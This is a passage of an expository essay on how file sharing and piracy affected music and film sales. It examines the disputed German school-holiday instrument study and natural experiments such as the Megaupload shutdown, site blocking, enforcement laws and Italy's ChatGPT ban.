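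Hong corrected for this by matching households on propensity scores, which estimate how likely a household is to belong to one group rather than another, given its characteristics. In effect, he compared internet users after Napster with similar households from the other groups and periods. According to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, the standard method attributed the entire decline in record sales to file sharing, and the correction reduced that share to 20 percent. Households with children aged 6 to 17 accounted for most of the remaining effect, which makes it more likely that file sharing was the cause.

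An earlier version of the study, *The effect of napster on recorded music sales* (Hong, 2004), gave different figures. Hong used data on 56,951 households from 1996 to 2001 and found that the internet, and plausibly Napster, had reduced the average household's spending on music by $2.46 a quarter, which accounted for 33 percent of the fall in sales in 2000. Hong separately attributed 37 percent of the fall to changes in the prices of other entertainment and 45 percent to the end of the switch from LPs to CDs. The three shares add up to 115 percent, so at least one is too large, and Hong acknowledged that the 33 percent might include other causes.

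Matching removes only differences that the survey recorded, such as age and income. If the newcomers also cared less about music than early users of the same age and income, the 20 percent figure still contains some of the bias.

### Looking for signs of file sharing in total sales

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf supported their main study with several simpler comparisons. In one, CD spending by households without a computer fell 43 percent between 1999 and 2004. The mix of households in this group changed over that period, and the starting year is also a problem because, according to the RIAA's summary of Michel's paper, the group's spending had jumped 20 percent in 1999. If the two calculations are comparable, the fall measured from 1998 is about 32 percent, which is still large and hard to blame on downloading.

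Two other comparisons used seasonal and regional differences in file sharing. The number of American file sharers drops by about 12 percent in the summer, when college students lose their fast campus connections. If downloads replace purchases, summer's share of annual sales should have risen once Napster appeared. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also noted that Americans got over a third of their files from western Europe. Evening hours there overlap with those on the East Coast but not the West Coast, so sales should have fallen more in the East.

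Neither share changed much, but neither would have changed much even if file sharing had greatly reduced sales. The table shows what the shares would have been if file sharing had cost the industry 3 or 20 percent of sales. It assumes that losses were 12 percent smaller in summer and 10 percent larger in the eastern time zone than elsewhere, though the second figure is a guess.

| Share of US album sales | Before file sharing | Expected after a 3% loss | Expected after a 20% loss | Observed average | Observed yearly range |
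|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September | 37.0% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 37.2% | 35.9–37.8% |
| Eastern time zone | 43.9% | 43.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 42.7–44.0% |

The summer figure is closer to the prediction for a small loss, and the eastern figure falls between the two predictions. In both cases, the shares vary more from year to year than the predictions differ from each other, so the tests have too little power to tell a modest loss from a severe one.

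Liebowitz later tried to replicate these comparisons. He argued that summer 2003 should not count, because it followed the announcement of the first lawsuits against file sharers. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that a drop in file sharing should raise sales whatever its cause. They have a point, but the test is weak whether or not that summer is included.

In monthly data from August 2002 to May 2006, each additional million file sharers was associated with 0.43 million fewer albums sold per month, with a standard error of 0.33 million. At the average of 5 million users, that is a loss of 2.1 million albums a month, or about 4 percent of sales. The estimate is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval includes losses of up to about 10 percent and gains of up to 2 percent.

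Liebowitz calculated that the loss was at least twice as large as Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had reported. They objected that he had multiplied by the 5.5 million users of 2004, whereas they put the average since 2000 at about 3.7 million. That objection is right for a cumulative loss. They also objected to his control for unemployment, because unemployment was strongly correlated with the number of file sharers (−0.87). This objection is less convincing. The correlation does make the estimate less precise, but leaving unemployment out could bias it. File sharing grew as unemployment fell, so if the improving economy was raising record sales, an estimate without the control would miss part of the damage.

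Comparisons between genres also disagreed. Liebowitz found larger losses in the genres most exposed to file sharing, while Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found no significant link between a genre's downloads per album and its sales growth from 1999 to 2005. But at the average level of downloads, the margin of error on their estimate was about plus or minus 60 percentage points of growth.

### Why the size remained open

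After correcting for differences between people or places, Rob and Waldfogel, Zentner, Liebowitz and Hong all found that file sharing reduced music purchases. Because they used different data and some of their errors probably ran in opposite directions, it is reasonable to believe that file sharing caused some loss. But their estimates of the loss ranged from a fifth of the decline in music sales to more than all of it. Larger samples would not have narrowed that range much, since Hong's estimate changed fivefold because he changed the comparison rather than the amount of data.

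Turning a loss per download into a total loss also requires the number of downloads. If Rob and Waldfogel's rate of one lost sale per five albums downloaded applied to the whole country, and an album had ten songs, the estimate of 169 million files a month would imply about 41 million lost albums a year, or 5 percent of the 803 million CDs sold in 2002. The estimate of five billion files a month would imply 1.2 billion lost albums, more than the industry sold. The students also seem to have counted an album as downloaded once they had three or four of its songs, which would raise both loss estimates.

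To get a firmer answer, researchers needed to observe downloads directly and find something that changed the number of downloads without changing how much people wanted the music. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf used server logs to observe downloads and German school holidays as the source of change.

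## The school-holiday study and the dispute over its instrument

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf got their download records from two servers on OpenNap, a network that worked much like Napster. Users logged on to a central server, which tracked every search and transfer. Most users did not know about the tracking, so the logs avoid the misreporting that weakens surveys. The logs cover 17 weeks, from 8 September to 31 December 2002, and contain 1.75 million transfers, or about 0.01 percent of the world's downloads at the time.

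Americans made 260,889 of the audio downloads. A matching program compared the file names with 10,271 songs on 680 albums, which the researchers drew at random from SoundScan's sales charts, and found 47,709 matches. Only 18 percent of the downloads matched, but most of the other files were probably songs outside the sample. When the researchers checked 2,000 unmatched files by hand, they found only five that the program should have caught. They then paired each album's weekly downloads with its sales in the same week, which gave 10,093 album-weeks. The average album-week had 4.4 downloads and 9,580 sales, but the median number of downloads was zero.

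They also compared their logs with 25,000 downloads from Kazaa, the leading network at the time, and could not reject the hypothesis that both samples came from the same population. This does not establish that the two were alike, though a test of that size would probably have detected a large difference.

### From a correlation to an instrument

In a simple regression of sales on downloads, the coefficient was 1.093. Sales are in thousands, so each extra download on the two servers was associated with 1,093 more album sales. Popular albums attract both buyers and downloaders, so this is almost no evidence of the effect of file sharing. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf then added album fixed effects, which compare each album with itself in other weeks and so remove lasting differences in popularity. The coefficient fell to 0.277. It was still positive, probably because popularity changes from week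 to week. For example, file sharers largely ignored one of the biggest albums in the sample until it went on sale in week 10, when downloads and sales rose sharply together.

An instrument can separate the effect of downloads from the effect of popularity. In the first stage, researchers estimate how much the instrument changes downloads. In the second stage, they estimate how sales vary with the downloads predicted from the instrument, ignoring all other variation in downloads. With a single instrument, this amounts to dividing the difference in sales by the difference in downloads. Suppose an album has 10 downloads and 1,000 sales in an ordinary week, but 12 downloads and 990 sales in a week when something makes downloading easier. Two extra downloads went with 10 fewer sales, so the estimated effect is a loss of 5 sales per download.

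This calculation is valid only if whatever made downloading easier did not affect sales in any other way, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. Researchers can look for signs that it fails, but they cannot prove that it holds. The estimate is also local, meaning it measures the effect of only those downloads that the instrument caused. Other downloads may replace more or fewer sales.

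Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's main instrument was the number of German pupils on school holiday each week. Germany supplied 16.5 percent of the files that Americans downloaded, more than any other foreign country. Pupils on holiday could spend more time online and stay up into the American evening, so more files would be available and Americans would wait less for them. The 16 German states stagger their holidays to spread out tourist traffic, which has nothing to do with American demand for records.

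In the first stage, each additional million pupils on holiday raised downloads by 0.671 per album per week, with a standard error of 0.054. In the second stage, the effect of downloads on sales was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.194. The product of the two coefficients implies that having a million more German pupils on holiday was associated with about two more copies sold per album, against average weekly sales of 9,580.

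Further versions of the model added three instruments, each multiplying the number of pupils on holiday by one other variable. These variables were whether the band was touring Germany, whether the song titles had unusual spellings (which made files harder to find), and the album's position in the German charts. Because these instruments differ between albums, some versions could include week effects, which remove anything common to all albums in a given week.

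The exclusion restriction would fail if German holidays coincided with something else that changes American record sales. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf collected the dates of breaks at 157 American colleges and found that these did not account for the effect of German holidays on downloads. A statistical test also found no conflict between the instruments. That test is less reassuring because every instrument includes the number of pupils on holiday, so all of them could be biased in the same direction.

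The Christmas season is the most obvious possible confounder, because American record sales climb through the autumn. The models control for this with either a flexible time trend or week effects. In *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*, Liebowitz reported in 2010 that German holidays were related to American record sales. He left this out of his published critique six years later because the other variables in the model might remove the relationship. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, who put the raw correlation at −0.02 over the whole period, have the stronger argument on this point.

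### How much the study could rule out

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf converted a coefficient into albums per year by multiplying it by 240 million. This factor is the product of the 47,709 matched downloads, 1,000 (because sales are in thousands), and 5.04, which scales up from the sampled albums and weeks to all albums and the whole of 2002. The table applies this conversion to five of their models, using their margin of two standard errors.

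| Source of variation | Coefficient (standard error) | Annual change in albums sold | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils on holiday only | 0.003 (0.194) | +0.7 million | −92 to +94 million |
| Plus tours, spellings and German charts | −0.010 (0.158) | −2.4 million | −78 to +73 million |
| Separate holiday effect for each album | 0.005 (0.062) | +1.2 million | −29 to +31 million |
| Tours, spellings and charts, with week effects | −0.027 (0.270) | −6.5 million | −136 to +123 million |
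| Separate holiday effect for each album, with week effects | 0.037 (0.065) | +8.9 million | −22 to +40 million |

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf wrote that they could reject a loss of more than 24.1 million albums, or 3 percent of sales, in all their specifications, even the least precise. But in the table, the model with the coefficient of −0.027 allows a loss of 136 million albums, which is 17 percent of the CDs sold in 2002 and much more than that year's fall in sales of 80 million. According to a note under their table of bounds, 24.1 million is the median of the lower bounds across the models. About half the models therefore allow larger losses, and the study does not rule out a loss above 3 percent.

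They also concluded that the loss could not have exceeded 6 million albums, or 0.7 percent of sales. This figure comes from the five models with the smallest standard errors. A model with a small standard error can still be wrong, and choosing models that way guarantees a narrow confidence interval.

By the 2.8 rule, the model with holidays alone had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.54, or 130 million albums a year. Rob and Waldfogel's rate of one lost sale per five albums downloaded corresponds to a coefficient of −0.2, if each download on the two servers stands for 10,000 in the country as a whole and an album has ten songs. That would be 48 million lost albums, or 60 percent of the 2002 decline in album sales. The model had less than one chance in five of detecting a loss of that size, so its estimate of almost zero does not contradict theirs.

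Even these standard errors may be too small. In a 2004 version of the paper, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf attributed the precision of their estimates to their sample of more than 10,000 album-weeks. But the number of German pupils on holiday is the same for every album in a given week, so the main instrument takes only 17 values. The sixth-degree time trend and the overall average together can fit seven of those, which leaves about ten independent pieces of information.

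The loss of precision depends on how much the albums' sales move together, as with the workers who shared a town or occupation. Each week has about 594 albums. If just 1 percent of the unexplained variation in sales is common to all albums in a week, the 10,093 album-weeks carry only as much information as roughly 1,450 independent observations. The standard error then rises from 0.194 to about 0.51, and the interval extends to a loss of 245 million albums. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody outside the project can calculate the real figure. The standard errors in the published tables are labeled robust, with no mention of an adjustment for albums sharing a week.

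Week effects deal with this problem, but they also remove the number of pupils on holiday, which doesn't vary within a week. The estimate then depends on factors such as whether a band was touring Germany, which was the case in only about 30 of the 10,093 album-weeks. That is why the model with week effects has the largest standard error in the table.

Giving each album its own holiday effect reduces the standard error to about 0.06, but it requires more than 650 instruments. With so many, the first stage also fits chance movements in downloads, including those caused by changes in popularity. This pulls the estimate towards that of the simple regression, which was positive, so these more precise models are biased towards finding no harm.

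Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also ran many robustness checks, such as leaving out December or albums that nobody downloaded. Nearly all the estimates were statistically insignificant, but an imprecise method would produce that result whether or not file sharing hurt sales. Without December, the standard error of the model with all four holiday instruments rises from 0.158 to 0.376.

### The wrong average for German holidays

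Liebowitz published his main critique, *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*, in 2016. One of his objections was that the study's average number of German pupils on holiday was about four times too high, which he calculated from the German school calendar. The study reports an average of 9.855 million out of a maximum of 12.491 million, or 79 percent, for September to December, when German pupils spend most weeks in school.

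Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's reply later that year did not mention the error. In *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper*, Liebowitz (2017) argued that it affects their key variable and suggests that there may be other errors.

How much the error matters depends on what went wrong. If it was only in the table of averages, the regressions are unaffected. If it made every value too large by the same factor, the first-stage coefficient would be wrong but the second-stage coefficient would not, because the scale cancels in the division.

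The variable may instead count pupils who were in school. This fits the numbers better, because if 79 percent were in school, the remaining 21 percent is close to the correct share on holiday. It would also explain a contradiction that Liebowitz found. Over the 17 weeks, total downloads were lower when more German pupils were on holiday, with a correlation of −0.71 if the Christmas weeks are left out, yet the first stage shows holidays raising downloads.

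This mistake would also leave the second-stage estimate of 0.003 unchanged, because reversing the instrument changes the sign of both differences in the division. But the estimate would be hard to interpret, because German holidays would then have reduced American downloading, which would remove the reason for using them as an instrument. All this is a guess, but anyone with the original data could check it in minutes.

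### An effect too large for its cause

The first-stage estimate also looks too big. Multiplying the estimate, 0.671, by the reported average of 9.855 million pupils on holiday gives 6.6 downloads per album-week, but the actual mean was 4.4. Taken literally, the estimate implies that American downloads would fall by 150 percent if the average number of pupils on holiday went back to school. According to Glenn (2010), in *Dispute Over File Sharing's Harm to Music Sales Plays Again*, Liebowitz told a conference in Vienna that, if the estimate were right, a power failure in part of Germany would have ended American file sharing.

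Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that downloads are highly skewed, so a few heavily downloaded album-weeks drive the estimate. They gave an example in which the outcomes are 3, 0 and 0 when the instrument is low and 24, 0 and 0 when it is high. The mean is 4.5 and the estimated effect is 7, which does show that a coefficient can exceed the mean without being absurd. But the average outcome still rises from 1 to 8 when the instrument goes from low to high, so skewness does not make the effect any smaller.

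They also pointed out that moving from no pupils on holiday to all pupils on holiday adds 8.3 downloads, fewer than the mean for album-weeks with any downloads. That comparison mixes two samples, because the 8.3 is an average over all album-weeks, including those with no downloads.

Correcting the average number of pupils on holiday would make the result less absurd. If 2.6 million pupils were on holiday in a typical week, sending them all back to school would reduce downloads by 1.8, or about 40 percent. That is still a large reduction for one group of users in a country that supplied a sixth of the files.

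Liebowitz estimated the share of files that German holidays affected, to see how large the effect could plausibly be. He started with the 16.5 percent of American downloads that came from Germany and halved it, because he thought German users were overrepresented on the two servers. He then assumed that pupils controlled 15 percent of German files and that a typical holiday affected a quarter of pupils. This gave about 0.3 percent of the files available to Americans, and further reductions, including one for weekends, brought the estimate to 0.14 percent.

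Several of these steps are open to dispute. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf cited Expand Networks, a monitoring company, which put the German share of file sharers at 12.6 percent, close to their own 13.5 percent. Liebowitz answered that Expand had observed a line connecting about 10,000 Israeli customers to the United States, which seems a poor place to measure German influence on Americans. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also argued that he should have counted pupils over 17 and under 12, and that pupils made up about half of German file sharers. The estimate of one half assumes that hardly anyone over 24 shared files. Liebowitz calculated that even if that estimate were right, holidays would affect only 0.47 percent of files.

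They were right that the variation in holidays matters more than the average. Liebowitz accepted this, used the average week-to-week change, 13 percent of pupils, and got a lower figure of 0.07 percent. The standard deviation might be a better measure. In the study's own table it is equivalent to 29 percent of pupils, which would put the figure at about 0.16 percent, but none of these choices matters much.

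The objection holds even on the study's own assumptions. If pupils supplied half of the German files, they supplied about 8 percent of what Americans downloaded. Yet the first stage implies that moving from no pupils on holiday to all of them would raise American downloads by 8.4 per album-week, nearly twice the mean. As a percentage of mean downloads, that increase is more than 20 times the pupils' share of supply.

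Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's best answer is that the networks were congested. A typical file took 20 minutes to find and download, and they found that downloads started sooner and failed less often when more German pupils were on holiday. If American users were impatient, a small increase in supply could have had a larger effect. But the detailed logs behind this finding cover only four weeks, and so only four values of the instrument. They also come from the same servers, so whatever distorted the first stage could have distorted these results too.

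### A week out of step

While writing his 2017 response, Liebowitz noticed that the holiday series seemed to start a week before the download series. The downloads begin on Sunday 8 September. Pupils in Rhineland-Palatinate had their autumn holiday from 30 September to 11 October, the fourth and fifth weeks of the download data, but the study's holiday chart shows that holiday in the fifth and sixth weeks. Every German state began its Christmas holiday by 23 December, so all pupils should have been on holiday in week 16, but the chart shows hardly any.

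If the regressions contain the same error, they compare each week's American downloads with the previous week's German holidays. That would undermine the results, because files on a German pupil's computer help an American only while the computer is online. However, the text of the 2007 article correctly puts the Rhineland-Palatinate holiday in weeks 4 and 5, so the mistake may be confined to the chart. Liebowitz raised the problem after Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had published their reply, so the reply could not address it.

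### Whether the download counts can be trusted

The weekly number of American downloads on the two servers ranged from 1,347 in the second week to 29,755 in the eleventh. It rose from 4,468 to 20,936 between the ninth and tenth weeks. Liebowitz argued that other measures of file sharing showed nothing similar. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that many albums had not yet come out in the early weeks, and that their analysis excluded those album-weeks. But Liebowitz had used the total number of downloads, before any matching to albums. Unreleased albums also account for only about one in eight album-weeks, far too few to explain a twentyfold increase.

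The number of people using those two servers may simply have changed a lot. If so, week effects would remove most of the problem, provided the newcomers had similar tastes to the earlier users.

The two sides also disagreed about how well the download counts match other data. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf adjusted their weekly downloads for the number of album-weeks and reported a correlation of 0.49 with file-sharing traffic on Internet2, a high-speed network that mainly connects American universities. Liebowitz reported a correlation of −0.68 and printed all 34 weekly numbers. Those numbers give about −0.65, or −0.71 without the last three weeks, when students were going home for Christmas.

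The adjustment for album-weeks can hardly explain the difference, since the number of albums on sale changed far less than the number of downloads. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf did not publish their calculation. In the 2004 version of the paper, they had used Internet2's file-sharing traffic as an instrument on the grounds that heavy traffic slows downloads, which predicts a negative correlation between traffic and downloads.

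The claim of 0.49 therefore looks wrong, but this does not show that the server logs are unreliable. Liebowitz himself says that a university network is a poor guide to file sharing nationwide.

### Unpublished data and closed journals

Most of these questions would be easy to settle with the original data. According to Liebowitz (2017), in an account that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted on his blog, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf publicly promised to release their download data but never did. Four years after the promise, they told reporters they had signed a non-disclosure agreement, which they declined to show. Gelman warned his readers that they were hearing only one side. In 2010, Glenn described the data as confidential and proprietary, and noted that sceptics had therefore been unable to replicate the central analysis.

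A duty of confidentiality to the servers' operators is a legitimate reason to withhold logs that contain users' names and addresses. It is less clear why that duty would cover weekly totals per album. The German school calendar is public, and releasing the holiday variable alone would have shown whether its average was a misprint.

The *Journal of Political Economy*, which published the study, requires authors to disclose their data. According to *The Problematic "famous file-sharing paper"*, which translates a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt, the rule did not apply because the journal had accepted the paper before the rule took effect. Liebowitz submitted a comment to the journal, but its editor, Steven Levitt, rejected it after asking Strumpf for a reply and using that reply as an anonymous referee's report. In *Controversy Over JPE Paper on File Sharing* (Klein, 2008), the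 economist Peter Klein said the handling of the comment troubled him less than the authors' refusal to share their data and the journal's refusal to insist.

In 2016 *Econ Journal Watch*, which had accepted Liebowitz's critique, invited Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf to respond in the same issue. They published their reply in *Information Economics and Policy* instead. The editor of that journal had written papers with Oberholzer-Gee, who had also served on her dissertation committee. The journal received the reply on 13 October and published it in December. When Liebowitz submitted a rejoinder, the editor rejected it in January, saying that further debate about this one paper was "not helpful to researchers actively working in this area". She offered to consider new evidence on piracy.

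This journal had just published one side of the dispute, and the study was still influential, though an editor may reasonably tire of a dispute over a nine-year-old paper. The decision left a claimed correlation of 0.49 on record in a journal that did not print the numbers contradicting it. Liebowitz published his rejoinder in *Econ Journal Watch* and asked the *Journal of Political Economy* to attach a warning to the original study.

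Liebowitz's research centre received grants from the Recording Industry Association of America, and Strumpf cited this in 2008 as a possible reason for Liebowitz's persistence, according to *more on over economics of file sharing* (2008), a blog post that quotes a report in the Chronicle of Higher Education. Strumpf also said there that almost all of Liebowitz's criticisms concerned points "which are not central to our conclusions". That was fair at the time, when Liebowitz was mostly attacking the side comparisons, which he could check because their data were public. His later objections, however, concern the main instrument. The funding is a good reason to check Liebowitz's figures. Readers can do that because he published them, but they cannot check the figures in the original study.

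### What weekly changes cannot show

Even with perfect data, this design could detect only lost sales that follow week-to-week changes in downloading. Suppose file sharing gradually led a listener to stop thinking of record shops as the place to get music, so that she bought 12 albums in 1999 and 6 in 2002. In a week when German pupils are on holiday, she finds files a little faster and downloads two more songs, but she buys no fewer albums than usual. The estimated effect is zero, although file sharing has halved her purchases.

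The controls remove this kind of harm from the data. Album fixed effects subtract each album's average sales over the 17 weeks, an average that already reflects any loss that built up before September 2002. The time trend or week effects absorb any further gradual decline that albums share. The study then tests only whether an album sells less than usual in weeks when it is unusually easy to download.

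Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf considered a version of this objection, which they called the dropout hypothesis. They replied that 90 percent of the file sharers they had surveyed had recently bought a CD, but that figure would include people who had cut their purchases by half. They also scaled up their downloads to match the growth in Kazaa's users, and tested whether downloads reduced sales up to six weeks later. They found no significant effect in either test. But the growth adjustment is the same for all albums in a week, and six weeks is a short time for a habit that may have taken three years to change.

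A related problem is that the estimate is local, meaning that it reflects only the downloads that German holidays affected. The holidays mainly changed how long Americans had to wait for a file. Someone who wanted an album enough to buy it would probably have put up with a longer wait. Downloads that depended on a few minutes' difference were more likely to be of songs that people hardly cared about and would never have paid for. The average download may therefore have replaced more sales than the downloads this instrument can measure. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf discussed local effects only in terms of musical taste, and showed that German and American tastes overlapped.

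Evidence about AI from short interruptions would have the same limitation. If a chatbot went down for an afternoon and visits to reference websites barely rose, that would show how its users respond to a brief outage, but not how many of them would still visit those sites regularly if the chatbot had never existed. To detect a change in habits, researchers need a change in access that lasts long enough for people to form new habits or go back to old ones.

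## Shutdowns, bans and staged launches as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes access to a technology for some people and not for others. For example, prosecutors might close a website, a regulator might ban a service, or a company might launch a tool in one country before another. Courts and governments produced several such events for file sharing, and there have been a few for AI.

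### Reading an event-study graph

The basic method is difference-in-differences, which Hong also used for Napster. An event-study graph shows the comparison week by week. Suppose a regulator blocks chatbots in country A but not in country B, and A's visits to reference websites have been 80 percent of B's. If the ratio stays near 80 percent until the block and then jumps to 88 percent, the line on the graph stays near zero until the block and then rises to 10 percent.

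That step measures the effect of the block only if three conditions hold. First, the regulator's timing must have had nothing to do with demand. If it acted because chatbot use in A was soaring, A was already on an unusual path. Second, the two countries must have been moving in parallel beforehand, because a divergence that began before the block, called a pre-trend, can look like an effect of the block. If A's ratio had been rising by one point a week all along, its average would be 8 points higher in the eight weeks after the block than in the eight weeks before, even if the block did nothing. Third, nothing else that matters can have changed in only one of the countries at the same time. The graph helps to check for pre-trends, but it cannot separate the effect of the block from that of a school holiday that started in the same week.

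### Megaupload and digital film sales

On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice closed Megaupload, a site where users stored files, many of them pirated films, and shared links to them. The site had at one point carried 4 percent of the world's internet traffic. No reports of the closure leaked beforehand, so film demand probably had no influence on the date.

The closure of Megaupload affected every country at once, so no country could serve as a control. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, therefore compared countries by how much they had used the site. In December 2011, visitors to Megaupload and its sister site Megavideo amounted to 17 percent of internet users in Spain, 11 percent in France and less than 2 percent in the United States. Three major studios supplied weekly figures for digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. If the closure pushed pirates towards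 legal downloads, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular.

After allowing each country its own sales trend, Danaher and Smith found that each extra percentage point of Megaupload users in a country was associated with a 2.5 to 3.3 percent rise in sales. They concluded that the site's closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the following 18 weeks.

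In Danaher and Smith's event-study graph, sales moved in parallel across countries from September to mid-November, but at Christmas they rose much less in the countries that used Megaupload heavily. A comparison that starts from this low point would include an ordinary January recovery in the estimated effect of the closure. Danaher and Smith therefore dropped the whole Christmas season, which gave the 2.5 percent estimate. They also repeated the analysis for the following winter as a placebo test. The Christmas dip appeared again, but sales in the heavy-use countries did not rise afterwards, which is good evidence that the closure caused the 2012 rise.

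The total increase in sales is less certain than the finding that sales rose. The relationship comes mostly from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, but the United States accounted for 63 percent of sales before the closure. The model implies that sales rose by more than half in Spain and by about 5 or 6 percent in the United States. Applying the lower coefficient to each country's earlier sales puts about two fifths of the extra sales in the United States. That estimate assumes Americans responded as the pattern across other countries predicts.

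The estimate is also a relative effect, the gap that opened between heavy-use and light-use countries. It differs from the aggregate effect, the total change for everyone, if the closure also changed behaviour where hardly anyone used Megaupload, for instance because the news frightened users of other pirate sites. The model treats any rise common to all 12 countries as background.

### The same closure at the box office

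Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, compared films instead of countries. They used archived pages from a site that listed links to pirated films to identify which of 308 films Megaupload had carried. They compared the weekend box office revenues of those films and the others in 14 countries, before and after the closure.

On average, the closure appeared to cut a film's revenue by about two thirds. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 91 percent to a gain of 17 percent. A conference version of the study, *Piracy and Movie Revenues*, called the effect "negative, yet insignificant". Revenue rose only for films in the top tenth by number of opening screens. Peukert and colleagues suggest that pirates tell their friends about films they have seen, and that this matters most to small films that cannot afford much advertising.

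The word-of-mouth idea is plausible, but the estimated effects are implausibly large. Only about 430 of the 7,731 film-weekends in the data came after the closure, and only about 145 of those belonged to films that Megaupload had apparently not carried. One test of the idea implies that the closure multiplied the takings of remakes about eightyfold, which suggests that a handful of films drive the result. The comparison group is also doubtful, because 88 percent of the sample was on Megaupload according to a second source, compared with 35 percent according to the first. The results were similar with the second source, but it leaves even fewer unaffected films for comparison.

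Even so, the two studies are consistent with each other. Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2025), in *Internet “piracy” and book sales*, point out that a pirated copy is a better substitute for a legal download than for a trip to the cinema. Word of mouth also helps a film while it is in cinemas, and any effect on later digital sales would probably have come too late to show up in Danaher and Smith's 18 weeks.

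The studies also average revenue changes differently. Suppose nine small films take $10,000 each and lose half of it when a pirate site closes, while a blockbuster takes $1 million and gains 10 percent. The average change per film is a 44 percent loss, yet total revenue rises by 5 percent, from $1,090,000 to $1,145,000. Danaher and Smith used each country's total, so blockbusters dominate their result. Peukert and colleagues gave a weekend of a tiny documentary as much weight as a weekend of a Harry Potter film. Someone who wants to know whether piracy hurts the film industry needs the total, but the per-film average is more useful for studying small producers.

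### Blocking one site, then 19, then 53

British courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, tracked the browsing of a panel of British internet users for three months on either side of each block. Everyone lost access, so the researchers compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely done so.

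| Block | Legal streaming visits, per earlier monthly visit to a blocked site | Average change in legal visits among affected users | Visits to other pirate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: 1 site | +0.14% (not significant) | No lasting rise | Up |
| 2013: 19 sites | +1.3% | +8% | Down for file-hosting sites, possibly up for others |
| 2014: 53 sites | +1.0% to +1.7% | +7% to +12% | Down |

After the first block, heavy users of The Pirate Bay moved to other pirate sites or used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. The 95 percent interval for the 2012 result stops at about 0.5 percent per earlier visit, well below the later estimates, so imprecision alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Danaher and colleagues argue that a single block is easy to get round, but that when many sites are blocked at once, pirates have to search for unfamiliar ones and some decide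 that paying is less trouble.

Both the number of blocked sites and the legal alternatives changed between the three events. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the first block, so early on there was less for pirates to switch to. Heavy pirates were also taking up legal streaming faster than others before the first block, which violates the parallel-trends assumption for the most important outcome. With only three events and streaming growing throughout, researchers cannot separate the effect of the number of sites blocked from that of the quality of the legal alternative.

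The 2013 result is based on data for only ten groups of users, which is all that the company running the panel released. A stricter test suited to so few groups gives a p-value of 0.08, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Confidence in these results should rest mostly on the 2014 data, which cover 24,620 individuals. The research centre behind the study received gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade body, although the researchers say that nobody outside controlled the work.

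The 2014 effect was too small to notice in any one person. Affected users made between 0.16 and 0.25 more legal visits a month, or roughly one extra visit every four to six months. Across the 26 percent of users who had visited a blocked site, that adds up to between 0.9 and 1.5 million extra visits a month in Britain. The researchers could detect the effect because the block affected some people much more than others and they had data on each person's earlier behaviour.

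### Enforcement laws in France and Sweden

Governments also tried to reduce the demand for pirated files. Under a French law known as HADOPI, people caught sharing files received warnings, then penalties such as losing internet access on the third offence. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries and found that growing awareness of the law raised French sales by 22 to 25 percent.

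People became aware of the law over months of public debate, so the event has no sharp date and the estimate could include the effects of other changes in France during that time. Comparing genres helps with this problem. According to Danaher, Smith and Telang (2014), in *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, sales rose by 30 percent in the most pirated genres, such as rap, by 16 percent in rock and pop, and by 7 percent in genres with little piracy, such as classical and jazz. Even if the whole 7 percent had another cause, 23 points of the rise in the most pirated genres would remain. Total French music sales kept falling, and the claim is that they would have fallen faster without the law.

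Sweden made it easier in 2009 for copyright holders to take file sharers to court. The economists Adermon and Liang initially estimated that this raised CD sales by 27 percent and digital music sales by 48 percent. Their published estimate, as Danaher, Hersh and colleagues report it, was a 36 percent rise in overall music sales that lasted only six months. Sales then returned to normal as enforcement turned out to be lax. A study that stopped after 18 weeks, as the Megaupload study did, would have shown the large gain but not its disappearance.

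Neither law is as clean a natural experiment as the Megaupload closure. Governments pass laws against piracy partly because piracy is high and sales are falling, so the timing of the laws may be related to demand. A study of six countries with laws like the French one found no increase in box office revenue, which fits the view that a pirated film is a poor substitute for going to the cinema.

### Taking ChatGPT away

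At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. The order was about privacy, so it was probably not a response to changes in Italian workers' output. The rest of Europe kept access and could serve as the comparison group.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ChatGPT ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. In 2023 they reported, from a sample of more than 8,000 users, that Italians' output fell by about half relative to that of users in other European countries over the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block also rose. But in 2024 they analyzed more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code in the short run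 after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

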